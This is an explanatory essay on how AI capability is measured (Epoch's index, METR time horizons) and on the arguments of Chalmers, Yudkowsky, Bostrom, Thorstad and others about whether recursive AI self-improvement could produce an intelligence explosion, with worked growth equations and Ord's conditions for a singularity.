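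Thorstad anticipated the complaint that his measures track intelligence imperfectly. He invited critics to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible one. Playing strength is a candidate, and it comes from the data he relied on. He could fairly answer that it exaggerates growth in intelligence. The best chess program in 2021 was rated 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest rating any human has reached. That implies odds of about 46 to 1, but few people would say that the program understands chess 46 times as well as Carlsen did. Ratings, however, have no better claim than these odds to be the true scale. They are convenient for ranking players, but their designers never meant a gain of 100 points to represent a fixed amount of understanding.

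### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many standard tests of AI, called benchmarks, into one number. The index is needed because benchmarks quickly become outdated. An old one cannot separate today's best models, which all score near 100 percent, and a new one cannot separate the models of a few years ago, which all score near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joined such tests using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

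The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

which gives 50 percent when capability equals difficulty and approaches 0 or 100 percent on either side. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and s that best match all the scores at once. The slope shows how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from an expected 20 percent to 80 percent. On the much steeper ARC-AGI, it needs about 13.

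Benchmark scores do not determine where zero lies on the capability scale or how large a unit is. If we add ten to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predictions. The predictions also stay the same if we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is 15 percent above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the new scale and more than a third above it on the old one, but neither percentage is meaningful because the zero is arbitrary.

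Epoch AI's *FAQ* accepts that the absolute values are meaningless, but says that differences can be compared. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That, too, depends on a choice. Let A be e^C and B be e^D, and the formula for the expected score becomes

A^s / (A^s + B^s)

This version, A, predicts the same score as C for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could favour one over the other. Ho and colleagues found that C, the capability of the leading models, rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, which is equivalent to A growing by 73 percent a year.

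The index is still useful for ranking models that never took the same tests, but less so for judging how far AI is from human level. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that the index has no human baseline and no score that corresponds to artificial general intelligence.

### Does METR's time horizon have a natural unit?

METR's time horizon looks more concrete, because its unit is time. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of its tasks, most of which are in software. It then runs an AI model on each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve for how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though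 the model itself may finish them in minutes.

METR's curve has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of the human time as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch reports a quantity like C, while METR reports one like e^C. Ho and colleagues found that Epoch's index predicts the logarithm of the horizon fairly well, explaining 85 percent of its variation. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, a modest-looking rise of 20 points on the index goes with a sixteenfold rise in the horizon. The straight line on Epoch's chart and the upward curve on METR's therefore largely show the same progress.

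Measuring task length in hours does not give a natural unit of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time could hide a large change in the real pace of progress.

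The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Statistical choices also matter more as models solve most of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

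The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A consistent error shifts all the models' horizons together, so it does not change the growth rate. The reanalysis could not test for an error that grows with task difficulty, as would happen if METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks.

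These weaknesses do not cast doubt on whether AI is improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Which conclusions survive a change of scale?

Whether progress is sub-linear depends on the scale, but some conclusions, including whether and when AI reaches human level, hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. In the earlier example, people score 100. Squaring every score raises that to 10,000 and turns the square-root path, 10√t, into 100t. That path used to add less each year and now adds exactly 100 each year, but it still reaches human level 75 years from now. The linear path now speeds up, but it still takes 50 years.

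A sudden change of pace also remains visible when we stretch the axis smoothly, because a sharp corner in the curve stays a corner. This supports Epoch's practice of looking for breaks in its index's trend, although a change in the mix of benchmarks could also produce a break. A gradual bend is much weaker evidence, since we can straighten it by choosing another scale.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the most extreme claims depend less on the scale than the moderate ones do. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and if the quantity goes to infinity by a fixed date, its logarithm does so by the same date. Suppose capability equals one divided by the number of years left before a singularity. It is 1 with a year to go, 1,000 with about nine hours to go and a million with half a minute to go. Its base-10 logarithm at those moments is 0, 3 and 6. The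 logarithm stays small almost to the end, but it still passes every finite level before the year is up.

This works only when one measure growing without limit means the other does too. A percentage score doesn't meet that condition, because it stops at 100 however strong the model becomes. The paper gives the example of a machine's average time between failures, which goes to infinity when the machine becomes perfectly reliable. The share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 percent at that point, and nothing else remarkable need happen. METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's collection, at any length, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

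The claims "AI is growing exponentially" and "AI is growing only linearly" are incomplete until the speaker names a measure and a reason for choosing it, and so is a definition of an intelligence explosion as accelerating growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider both the index and the time horizon flawed. They apply their test for acceleration to algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit, since doubling it halves the computation needed for the same result. But efficiency measures how much computation AI needs to reach a given level of capability, and it could keep rising while the highest level stayed the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes models built on efficiency as models of a "labour explosion", in which the supply of AI workers grows rapidly but each worker need not become more intelligent.

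The measurement objection considerably weakens Thorstad's claim that intelligence has grown only linearly, but it does not establish the link he asks for between intelligence and the ability to design better machines. No chess program has designed its successor, even though the playing strength of chess programs has grown exponentially for sixty years.

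## Why have some thinkers expected an explosion, and do their arguments succeed?

Good left open whether each gain in capability would lead to another at least as large. Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom have each given reasons to expect that it would. Their evidence comes from the career of Alan Turing, the evolution of the human brain and the history of computer chips.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

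In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He argued that people will build human-level AI within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that within further decades AI will be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. A nuclear war could stop them, but Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will to build such systems.

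Whether we can go from human-level intelligence to slightly above it depends on the method we use. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they cannot improve that method to produce geniuses. Chalmers says software is different because programmers can improve almost any program they have written.

The explosion comes in the last step, which rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". Suppose the best system people can build is 10 percent more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, it can design a system 10 percent better than the best people can design, so its successor will be 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as intelligent as people. If the same reasoning applies to each successor, the system after n rounds will be 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent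 as people, which is more than 100 times after 49 rounds and nearly 14,000 times after 100. The thesis has to hold only for as many rounds as the explosion needs, not for all possible minds.

The logic is sound. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) answers the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had objected that ever smaller gains approach a limit. They do, but the thesis rules them out, so a critic has to show that the thesis is false. Chalmers himself thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

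He said little about why the gains would not shrink. He thought that, if anything, a 10 percent gain in intelligence would produce breakthroughs that made the next gain larger than 10 percent. His evidence was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, with Turing designing a computer and the average person "nothing of importance".

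Thorstad replies that this is evidence about a single, favourable moment. Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Even if returns were high in those years, they might not stay high through fifty rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with skill at design. He says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems.

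Chalmers anticipated the second complaint. He wrote that his argument does not need the concept of intelligence, only some ability, such as programming, that helps its owner build systems with more of the same ability. But Thorstad points out that the Turing case fits this version no better, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. It is also unclear whether Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person.

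Thorstad is right about the example, but it also has another flaw. Turing and the average person faced the same problems at the same time, so comparing them shows only that better designers do better at a given level of difficulty, which nobody disputes. Chalmers's argument requires designers to improve at least as fast as the remaining problems get harder, and one man's career cannot show that they do.

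The version about programming is still an improvement on Good's, because people can measure programming ability in AI systems. It also makes clear that programming ability could grow enormously while many other abilities, such as making peace, improve little.

Chalmers also reported a parody he heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. In it, a "superteacher" surpasses all existing teachers. Because training teachers is part of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, supposedly leading to a "teaching explosion". This would not happen, probably in part because pupils' brains have a fixed capacity. Engineers can give each new AI system a larger or better-designed "brain", so the parody does not refute Chalmers. But it shows that an argument of this form needs separate evidence of proportional returns to succeed.

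### Yudkowsky and the evolution of the brain

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for that evidence. He called the central quantity the "return on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by putting its current ability into improving itself.

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron can split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if the average neutron leads to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same multiplication from the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The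 example shows that the speed of growth depends on the delay as well as on the return, but Yudkowsky did not offer it as proof that AI would behave like uranium.

His main reason for expecting a high return was human evolution. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, and it worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals. Yet the brains of our ancestors grew at a steady or slightly rising pace for millions of years. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, he argued, growth should have slowed. Other species should also have had time to catch up. For instance, chimpanzees might have acquired a simple language while our ancestors were still developing complex grammar.

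Genetics gives this argument some mathematical support. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations to do so. With a 0.1 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.2 percent and the time rises to about 18,000 generations, or some 460,000 years at 25 years each. If each new mutation had brought a smaller benefit than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

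An AI that works on its own design would improve both its intelligence and the process that improves it, whereas evolution improved the brain without improving the process of evolution. Yudkowsky concluded that if a constant effort produced steady gains, an effort that grew with every gain would produce an explosion.

There are two ways to resist this argument, and the first is to question the evidence. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger as people competed more with their brains and less with their bodies, so steady progress could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky accepted that selection probably did intensify, but replied that the formula still sets a minimum benefit for each mutation. However, that minimum applies to reproductive success, not thinking. If people preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer than their rivals, a tiny mental improvement could bring many more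 children. Yudkowsky admitted this possibility but thought only a "baroque" reading of the record would show diminishing returns. He dismissed it too quickly, because his argument needs large gains in thinking and the formula can't show that they occurred.

*Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that evolution had more ways to increase intelligence than an AI that can change only its software. Faster neurons, more neurons, more connections and the extra calories from cooked food may all have contributed to human intelligence, and their effects may have multiplied. This difference matters less for a company that can also buy more chips.

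The other way is to accept the evidence and question what follows from it. If constant effort gives steady gains, and effort is proportional to intelligence, growth is exponential, but it can still be very slow. In the LessWrong post's example, the field has been doing research for 80 years when, in 2080, an AI becomes as good at AI research as all the world's researchers together. In its first year it adds one year's worth of progress to the existing 80, a gain of 1.25 percent. At that rate its software would take more than half a century to double in quality. The evolutionary record therefore gives some evidence that growth compounds, but doesn't show how fast.

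### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, separated the effort that goes into improving an AI from the difficulty of improving it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design work, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of work brings little progress. It doesn't have to keep rising. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, which gets harder once the edges are done but easier again when only a few pieces are left.

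Nick Bostrom expected optimization power to increase around human level, because a promising project would attract money and staff, and the AI would then start contributing to its own improvement. He used the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI contributes more than everyone else combined.

His best-known example shows how this could lead to a finite-time singularity. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort, c, and the system's intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall as intelligence rises, so Bostrom sets it at 1/I. This gives

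dI/dt = c ÷ (1/I) = cI

and a doubling time of 18 months means that c = ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month. He then adds the AI's own effort, which he assumes is equal to its intelligence:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

At the crossover the two contributions are equal, so I = c. If u is intelligence as a multiple of its level at the crossover, and t is the number of months since then, the solution is

u/(1 + u) = 2^(t/18 − 1)

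The figures Thorstad reports are correct. Intelligence doubles after 7.47 months and has grown a thousandfold after 17.97, which the book gives as 17.9. It has grown a millionfold about a minute before 18 months. At 18 months the right-hand side of the equation reaches 1, and u/(1 + u) can approach 1 only if u grows without limit.

The 18 months, however, are the doubling time Bostrom chose for the period before the crossover. If people had been doubling the system's intelligence every ten years, the same equation would put the singularity ten years after the crossover. The result depends even more on how recalcitrance changes. The next table keeps human effort constant and starts all three cases at the same speed.

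| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Halves whenever intelligence doubles (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Doubles whenever intelligence doubles | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

The three worlds would look fairly similar during the first doubling. The explosion in Bostrom's example comes almost entirely from assuming that AI keeps getting easier to improve, so his argument needs good evidence for that assumption.

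### Has anyone shown that recalcitrance is low?

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once AI reached human level. If engineers copied a human brain into a computer, they could quickly find ways to tune the copy. An AI that thought as well as a person but had read little could read the whole Library of Congress within weeks. More computers could run more copies. Thorstad accepts that improvements like these are plausible, but sees no reason why they should continue until AI is vastly more intelligent than people. A commenter in the LessWrong reading group post *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* likewise said that the gains from spare hardware and unread text were one-off and had probably been used up already. This now looks right for text, since today's models are trained on a large part of the internet at the start, long before they become good at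 research.

Bostrom also suggested that one missing insight might hold AI back, and that AI might leap far past human level once somebody found it. Alternatively, he suggested, a general reasoning ability might improve unnoticed until it overtook the specialised methods an AI was using. Thorstad replies that both are possible, but that Bostrom gave no evidence for either.

Bostrom's example assumes that constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he wrote was roughly in line with Moore's law and software progress combined. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, since doubling chip capacity took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

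This objection is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's equation uses effort per unit of improvement, while Thorstad's figure is effort per doubling. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they improved about three-millionfold. The last doubling therefore added vastly more capacity than the first for only 18 times the effort, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Bostrom assumes a steeper decline in his example, but his equation still produces a singularity at this rate.

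Thorstad's other objection, that chip capacity is not intelligence, is much stronger. Bostrom's equation treats the AI's intelligence as equal to the research effort it supplies, so I must mean research ability. Nobody has shown that a computer with twice as many transistors does twice as much research. If research ability rose only with the logarithm of chip capacity, it gained the same amount each year while the research effort grew eighteenfold. In that case recalcitrance did rise, and the equation gives growth slower than exponential.

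Bostrom offered the example as an illustration and said that physical limits would eventually end such growth. He could not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought a fast or moderate one, taking anything from minutes to years, was more likely. His equation is a good way to organise the question, but the history of chips does not support that forecast.

### Is intelligence mostly outside the brain?

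François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC test, thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*: "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

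Chollet also held that minds are specialised. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as writing that the human brain has built-in expectations of a body, such as hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. It reports that he expected intelligence to keep growing as civilisation and AI advance, but only linearly.

Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed the role of the body and culture in intelligence. He wrote in 2012 that if these are essential, engineers can give AI systems robotic bodies and the company of other intelligent systems. They could also simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain itself.

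In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's mockery of the belief that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural powers. He answered that humans fit this description from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 could seem magical to people in 1517. The second comparison helps Chollet more than Yudkowsky, since people in 1517 had much the same brains as we do but different culture and tools. The chimpanzee is the better example, because chimpanzees that grow up among people and their tools still do not become scientists.

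So either the brain or its surroundings can hold back progress. Mathematics needs little from the outside world, and AI has improved at it very fast. AI research is less self-contained, because researchers have to test their ideas on expensive chips. Chollet's argument gives a good reason to look for such bottlenecks, but it does not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. An AI that is good at engineering could also improve its own surroundings, for example by designing better chips.

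### Can one AI outrun the whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length, doubts that a single AI project could race ahead of everyone else. He thinks good AI depends more on getting many details right than on a few deep insights. Ideas also leak between companies, through conferences and through staff who change jobs. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson tests claims about AI by asking why people don't share each supposed advantage of machines, and why machines wouldn't face each human obstacle.

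Hanson nevertheless expects very fast growth. According to Yudkowsky, he has predicted that once computers can do skilled human work, the world economy will take between a month and a year to double. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years. So Hanson accepts that growth would accelerate but disputes where the acceleration would happen. If thousands of AI systems in hundreds of companies improved one another at an accelerating rate, that would still be an intelligence explosion, although no single project would rule the world.

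The writer Magnus Vinding is more sceptical. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that machines that help to build better machines are nothing new. People have always used earlier tools to make the latest ones, and computers have long done design work that no human could do. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip maker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel's faster chips ran better design software, which helped its engineers to design faster chips. Yet the company's percentage growth slowed as it got larger.

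Vinding also asks us to imagine that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy. If a million times as many AI programmers set to work, he thinks, chips and energy would soon limit what they could do. He therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question of whether the economy can. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology.

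A believer in an explosion can answer that Intel never reached Bostrom's crossover, because people still supplied most of the ideas and faster computers did not make its engineers think faster. But if machines speed up progress by taking over research tasks, progress should accelerate somewhat before they have taken over every task. Intel's growth is also a poor test of this, because a company's sales depend on its customers and competitors as well as the quality of its chips.

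Vinding's thought experiment works better against the idea that a more intelligent AI would immediately transform the physical world than against an explosion in capability. An AI could become a thousand times better at mathematics and programming without cars getting any faster. The economy still matters because AI research uses chips and electricity, but it may matter much less if researchers can get much more out of their existing chips.

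### What copying and speed would change

Unlike all the human examples, AI can be copied. A company needs to train an AI researcher only once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. A human scientist needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, then sleeps for a third of the day and explains ideas to colleagues through slow speech. Yudkowsky lists many such inefficiencies and suspects that humanity applies quite little total thinking power to a scientific problem.

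Research effort could therefore rise enormously even if no single system became more intelligent. Bostrom noted that twice the money buys roughly twice as many computers, and so twice as many copies. He wrote that a million dollars could buy thousands of copies of a program that runs on one personal computer, but that one needing a supercomputer would be far more expensive to copy. Leading AI models are closer to the second kind of program.

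Speed could add to the effect. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose human-level AI systems need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and they run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this early in the series. But in his 2012 reply, Chalmers suggested that even if better algorithms ran out, speed and numbers alone might get AI close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, did in five years.

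Copying is the best answer to sceptics who reason from human history, because no previous technology has multiplied the number of skilled researchers in this way. It also makes the proportionality thesis less important, since AI could speed up research without becoming more intelligent than its designers. But making a thousand copies gives only a one-time increase. For growth to keep accelerating, the copies' discoveries have to pay for more chips or let more copies run on the same chips. Factories do not produce chips faster just because the designers think faster. Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find because of the nature of the problems, so the easy discoveries will run out whether people or machines do the research.

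### Is sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim?

None of these arguments is decisive, so much depends on what we should believe without a decisive argument. Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims, meaning claims that are improbable before we look at the evidence for them, need extraordinary evidence. He considers rapid growth sustained over many orders of magnitude to be such a claim, and thinks we should give it little credence until its defenders produce strong evidence. Even Bostrom grants that no transition so large and so fast has ever happened "outside myth and religion".

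Yudkowsky distrusts predictions about AI based on past cases because the answer depends on which cases we compare it with. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with Moore's law, and Hanson with the arrival of farming and industry. One participant in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true so far. Yudkowsky says past cases are a good guide to this year's Christmas shopping because it is so much like last year's, but a worse guide to something that differs from all of them. He doesn't know how to settle a dispute between people who each insist on their own comparison.

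Chalmers argues that opponents should say exactly what would prevent an explosion, and that supporters should show that these obstacles would not prevent one. Thorstad has met the first demand by naming specific obstacles, including bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Supporters have found the second demand harder to meet, as the Turing example shows.

The burden of proof should also depend on how much someone claims. Bostrom's fast takeoff, in minutes, hours or days, needs very strong evidence, and he did not provide it. A much less extraordinary claim is that AI will speed up AI research for several years, and that capability will rise far beyond human level before the process slows. Growth accelerated when farming and later industry spread, and even Vinding accepts that the world economy's growth rate has risen rapidly in the past.

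Doubt about the arguments for an explosion is not evidence against one. The claim that AI research will never accelerate for long is also a prediction that needs support, since it implies that research problems will get harder at least as fast as AI gets better at solving them. Thorstad gives good reasons for low confidence in the extreme hypothesis, but they don't justify his claim that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". Even a low probability can matter in practice. Chalmers thought that a 1 percent chance of an explosion within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

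### What experts have thought

People who have studied the question disagree widely. In 2012 Chalmers sorted the 26 responses in a symposium on his original article by their view of an explosion in Good's sense. He counted about four that considered one likely and eleven that leaned that way or discussed the idea with sympathy. Three were mildly sceptical and seven entirely so. The sample was not representative, since the contributors included nine philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist and a psychiatrist.

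Thorstad cites several surveys from 2011 to 2022 and says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the hypothesis he rejects. He gives figures only for when researchers expected human-level AI, which they could expect without expecting an explosion to follow. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90 percent chance within 100, though the answers varied somewhat with the wording of the question.

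## When does self-improvement fade, hold steady or explode?

In the variations on Bostrom's example, the same feedback produced a thousandfold gain in 18 months or in about 2,150 years, depending on how hard AI was to improve as it got better. Researchers often study this with a simpler equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the speed at the start. The growth exponent, r, determines how the speed changes as capability rises. Better AI does more research, which raises r, but the remaining problems get harder, which lowers it. If these effects cancel out, r is 0 and the speed stays constant. Doubling capability doubles the speed at r = 1, quadruples it at r = 2, and halves it at r = −1.

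In every row of the next table, capability starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so capability initially rises at half a point a year.

| r | Kind of growth | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Sub-linear | Four times as long | 99 | About a million |
| 0 | Linear | Twice as long | 18 | 1,998 |
| 0.5 | Faster than linear, slower than exponential | 1.4 times as long | 8.6 | 122 |
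| 1 | Exponential | The same | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, with a finite-time singularity | Half as long | 1.8 | 1.998 |

At r = 2, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Capability passes every finite level before the end of year 2, where the model breaks down. The waiting times add up to a fixed total, as did the shrinking gains that kept AI below human level forever in the earlier case, but here the fixed total leads to an explosion instead of a ceiling.

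AI can be improving AI in every row of the table, even the first. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so research effort rises in proportion to capability, but the difficulty of gaining each further point rises in proportion to the square of capability. Then r is 1 − 2 = −1, and a tenfold rise in capability takes 99 years. If people had done the research with constant effort, r would have been −2 and the same rise would have taken 666 years. The feedback shortens the rise, but progress still slows throughout.

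A blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) considers a case between the rows. Perhaps designing machines is like chess, where exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains in rating. The speed of progress would then rise with the logarithm of intelligence, so growth would be barely faster than linear. If the speed is 0.5 × (1 + ln A), for example, a thousandfold rise takes about 300 years. The mathematics is right, but the comparison with chess has the weakness we saw earlier, since the same record shows exponential growth if we measure playing strength instead of ratings.

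The value of r also depends on how we measure capability, so any estimate of r applies only to the measure used. If we square every capability score, an r of 0 becomes 0.5 and an r of 2 becomes 1.5, while an r of 1 stays the same. If we take logarithms, exponential growth becomes linear, so an r of 1 becomes 0.

### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the point at which growth turns from exponential to singular. The novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the word "singularity" for a runaway change in technology. In Moravec's model, computers produce knowledge and knowledge improves computers. If the world's total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. But if knowledge both makes each computer more powerful and increases the number of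 computers, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, as at r = 2, and the model has a singularity.

Moravec was surprised that squaring was enough to give a singularity. He later found that any exponent above 1 gives one, though the date moves later as the exponent approaches 1 (Moravec 2003, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*). With the starting values in our table, the singularity comes in year 20 if the exponent, r, is 1.1 and in year 200 if r is 1.01. In the second case, the first tenfold rise comes only about 19 days sooner than it would with exponential growth.

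In the equation with A^r, then, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University argues that this is a peculiarity of the equation. In his counterexample, capability grows at a speed proportional to A log A. Each doubling of capability then raises the percentage growth rate by the same amount, so growth is super-exponential. But successive doublings get shorter only roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. As we have seen, this sum has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. If we square the logarithm, the doublings shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to a finite total, so growth again ends in a singularity.

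In general, the time needed for each small gain in capability is the gain divided by the speed of improvement at that level. We add up these times from today's capability to infinity. If the total is finite, there is a singularity, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

Growth without a singularity can be faster than growth with one. If the speed is 0.5 × A × (1 + ln A), there is no singularity, while r = 1.1 gives one in year 20. Yet by year 10, capability has grown by a factor of about 10^64 on the path without a singularity and only about a thousandfold at r = 1.1. Any real process would have hit some limit long before 10^64, and the path without a singularity would reach that limit first.

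Kurzweil, who popularized the word "singularity", preferred the A log A version. Sandberg (2009) reports his reasoning in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Doubling the number of internet users doubles the number of people who benefit, but the value to each rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Ord gives a similar example with AI researchers, each of whom gets a little more done when there are more colleagues to learn from. Kurzweil also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

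Some economists have rejected any model of knowledge that contains a singularity. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, because a model can be accurate for a long time before it breaks down. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take to mark where the theories stop applying. Sandberg's argument seems right. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite.

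### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

AI improves in rounds, because a better system has to exist before it can help build the next one. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, and this simplification makes a large difference in the most explosive cases.

Suppose that each round of self-improvement adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If each round takes a year, capability has only doubled after one year, whereas under the continuous version of the same rule it would already have reached infinity. With monthly rounds that each add a twelfth of the square, capability is about 7 after a year and nearly 6 million after eighteen months. It still always stays finite, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount.

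A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds to finish by a fixed date, which is possible only if the generation time, the length of one full round, shrinks towards zero. It also has to shrink fast enough. Ord proves that there is a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to more than any finite number.

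If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and together they raise capability past every level. Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can complete infinitely many ever shorter stretches.

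Even enormous gains in capability cannot produce a singularity if the rounds of self-improvement shorten too slowly. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and there is no singularity even though each round multiplies capability by 2^A. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly shorter, and there is a singularity even though each round adds only 1/n to capability.

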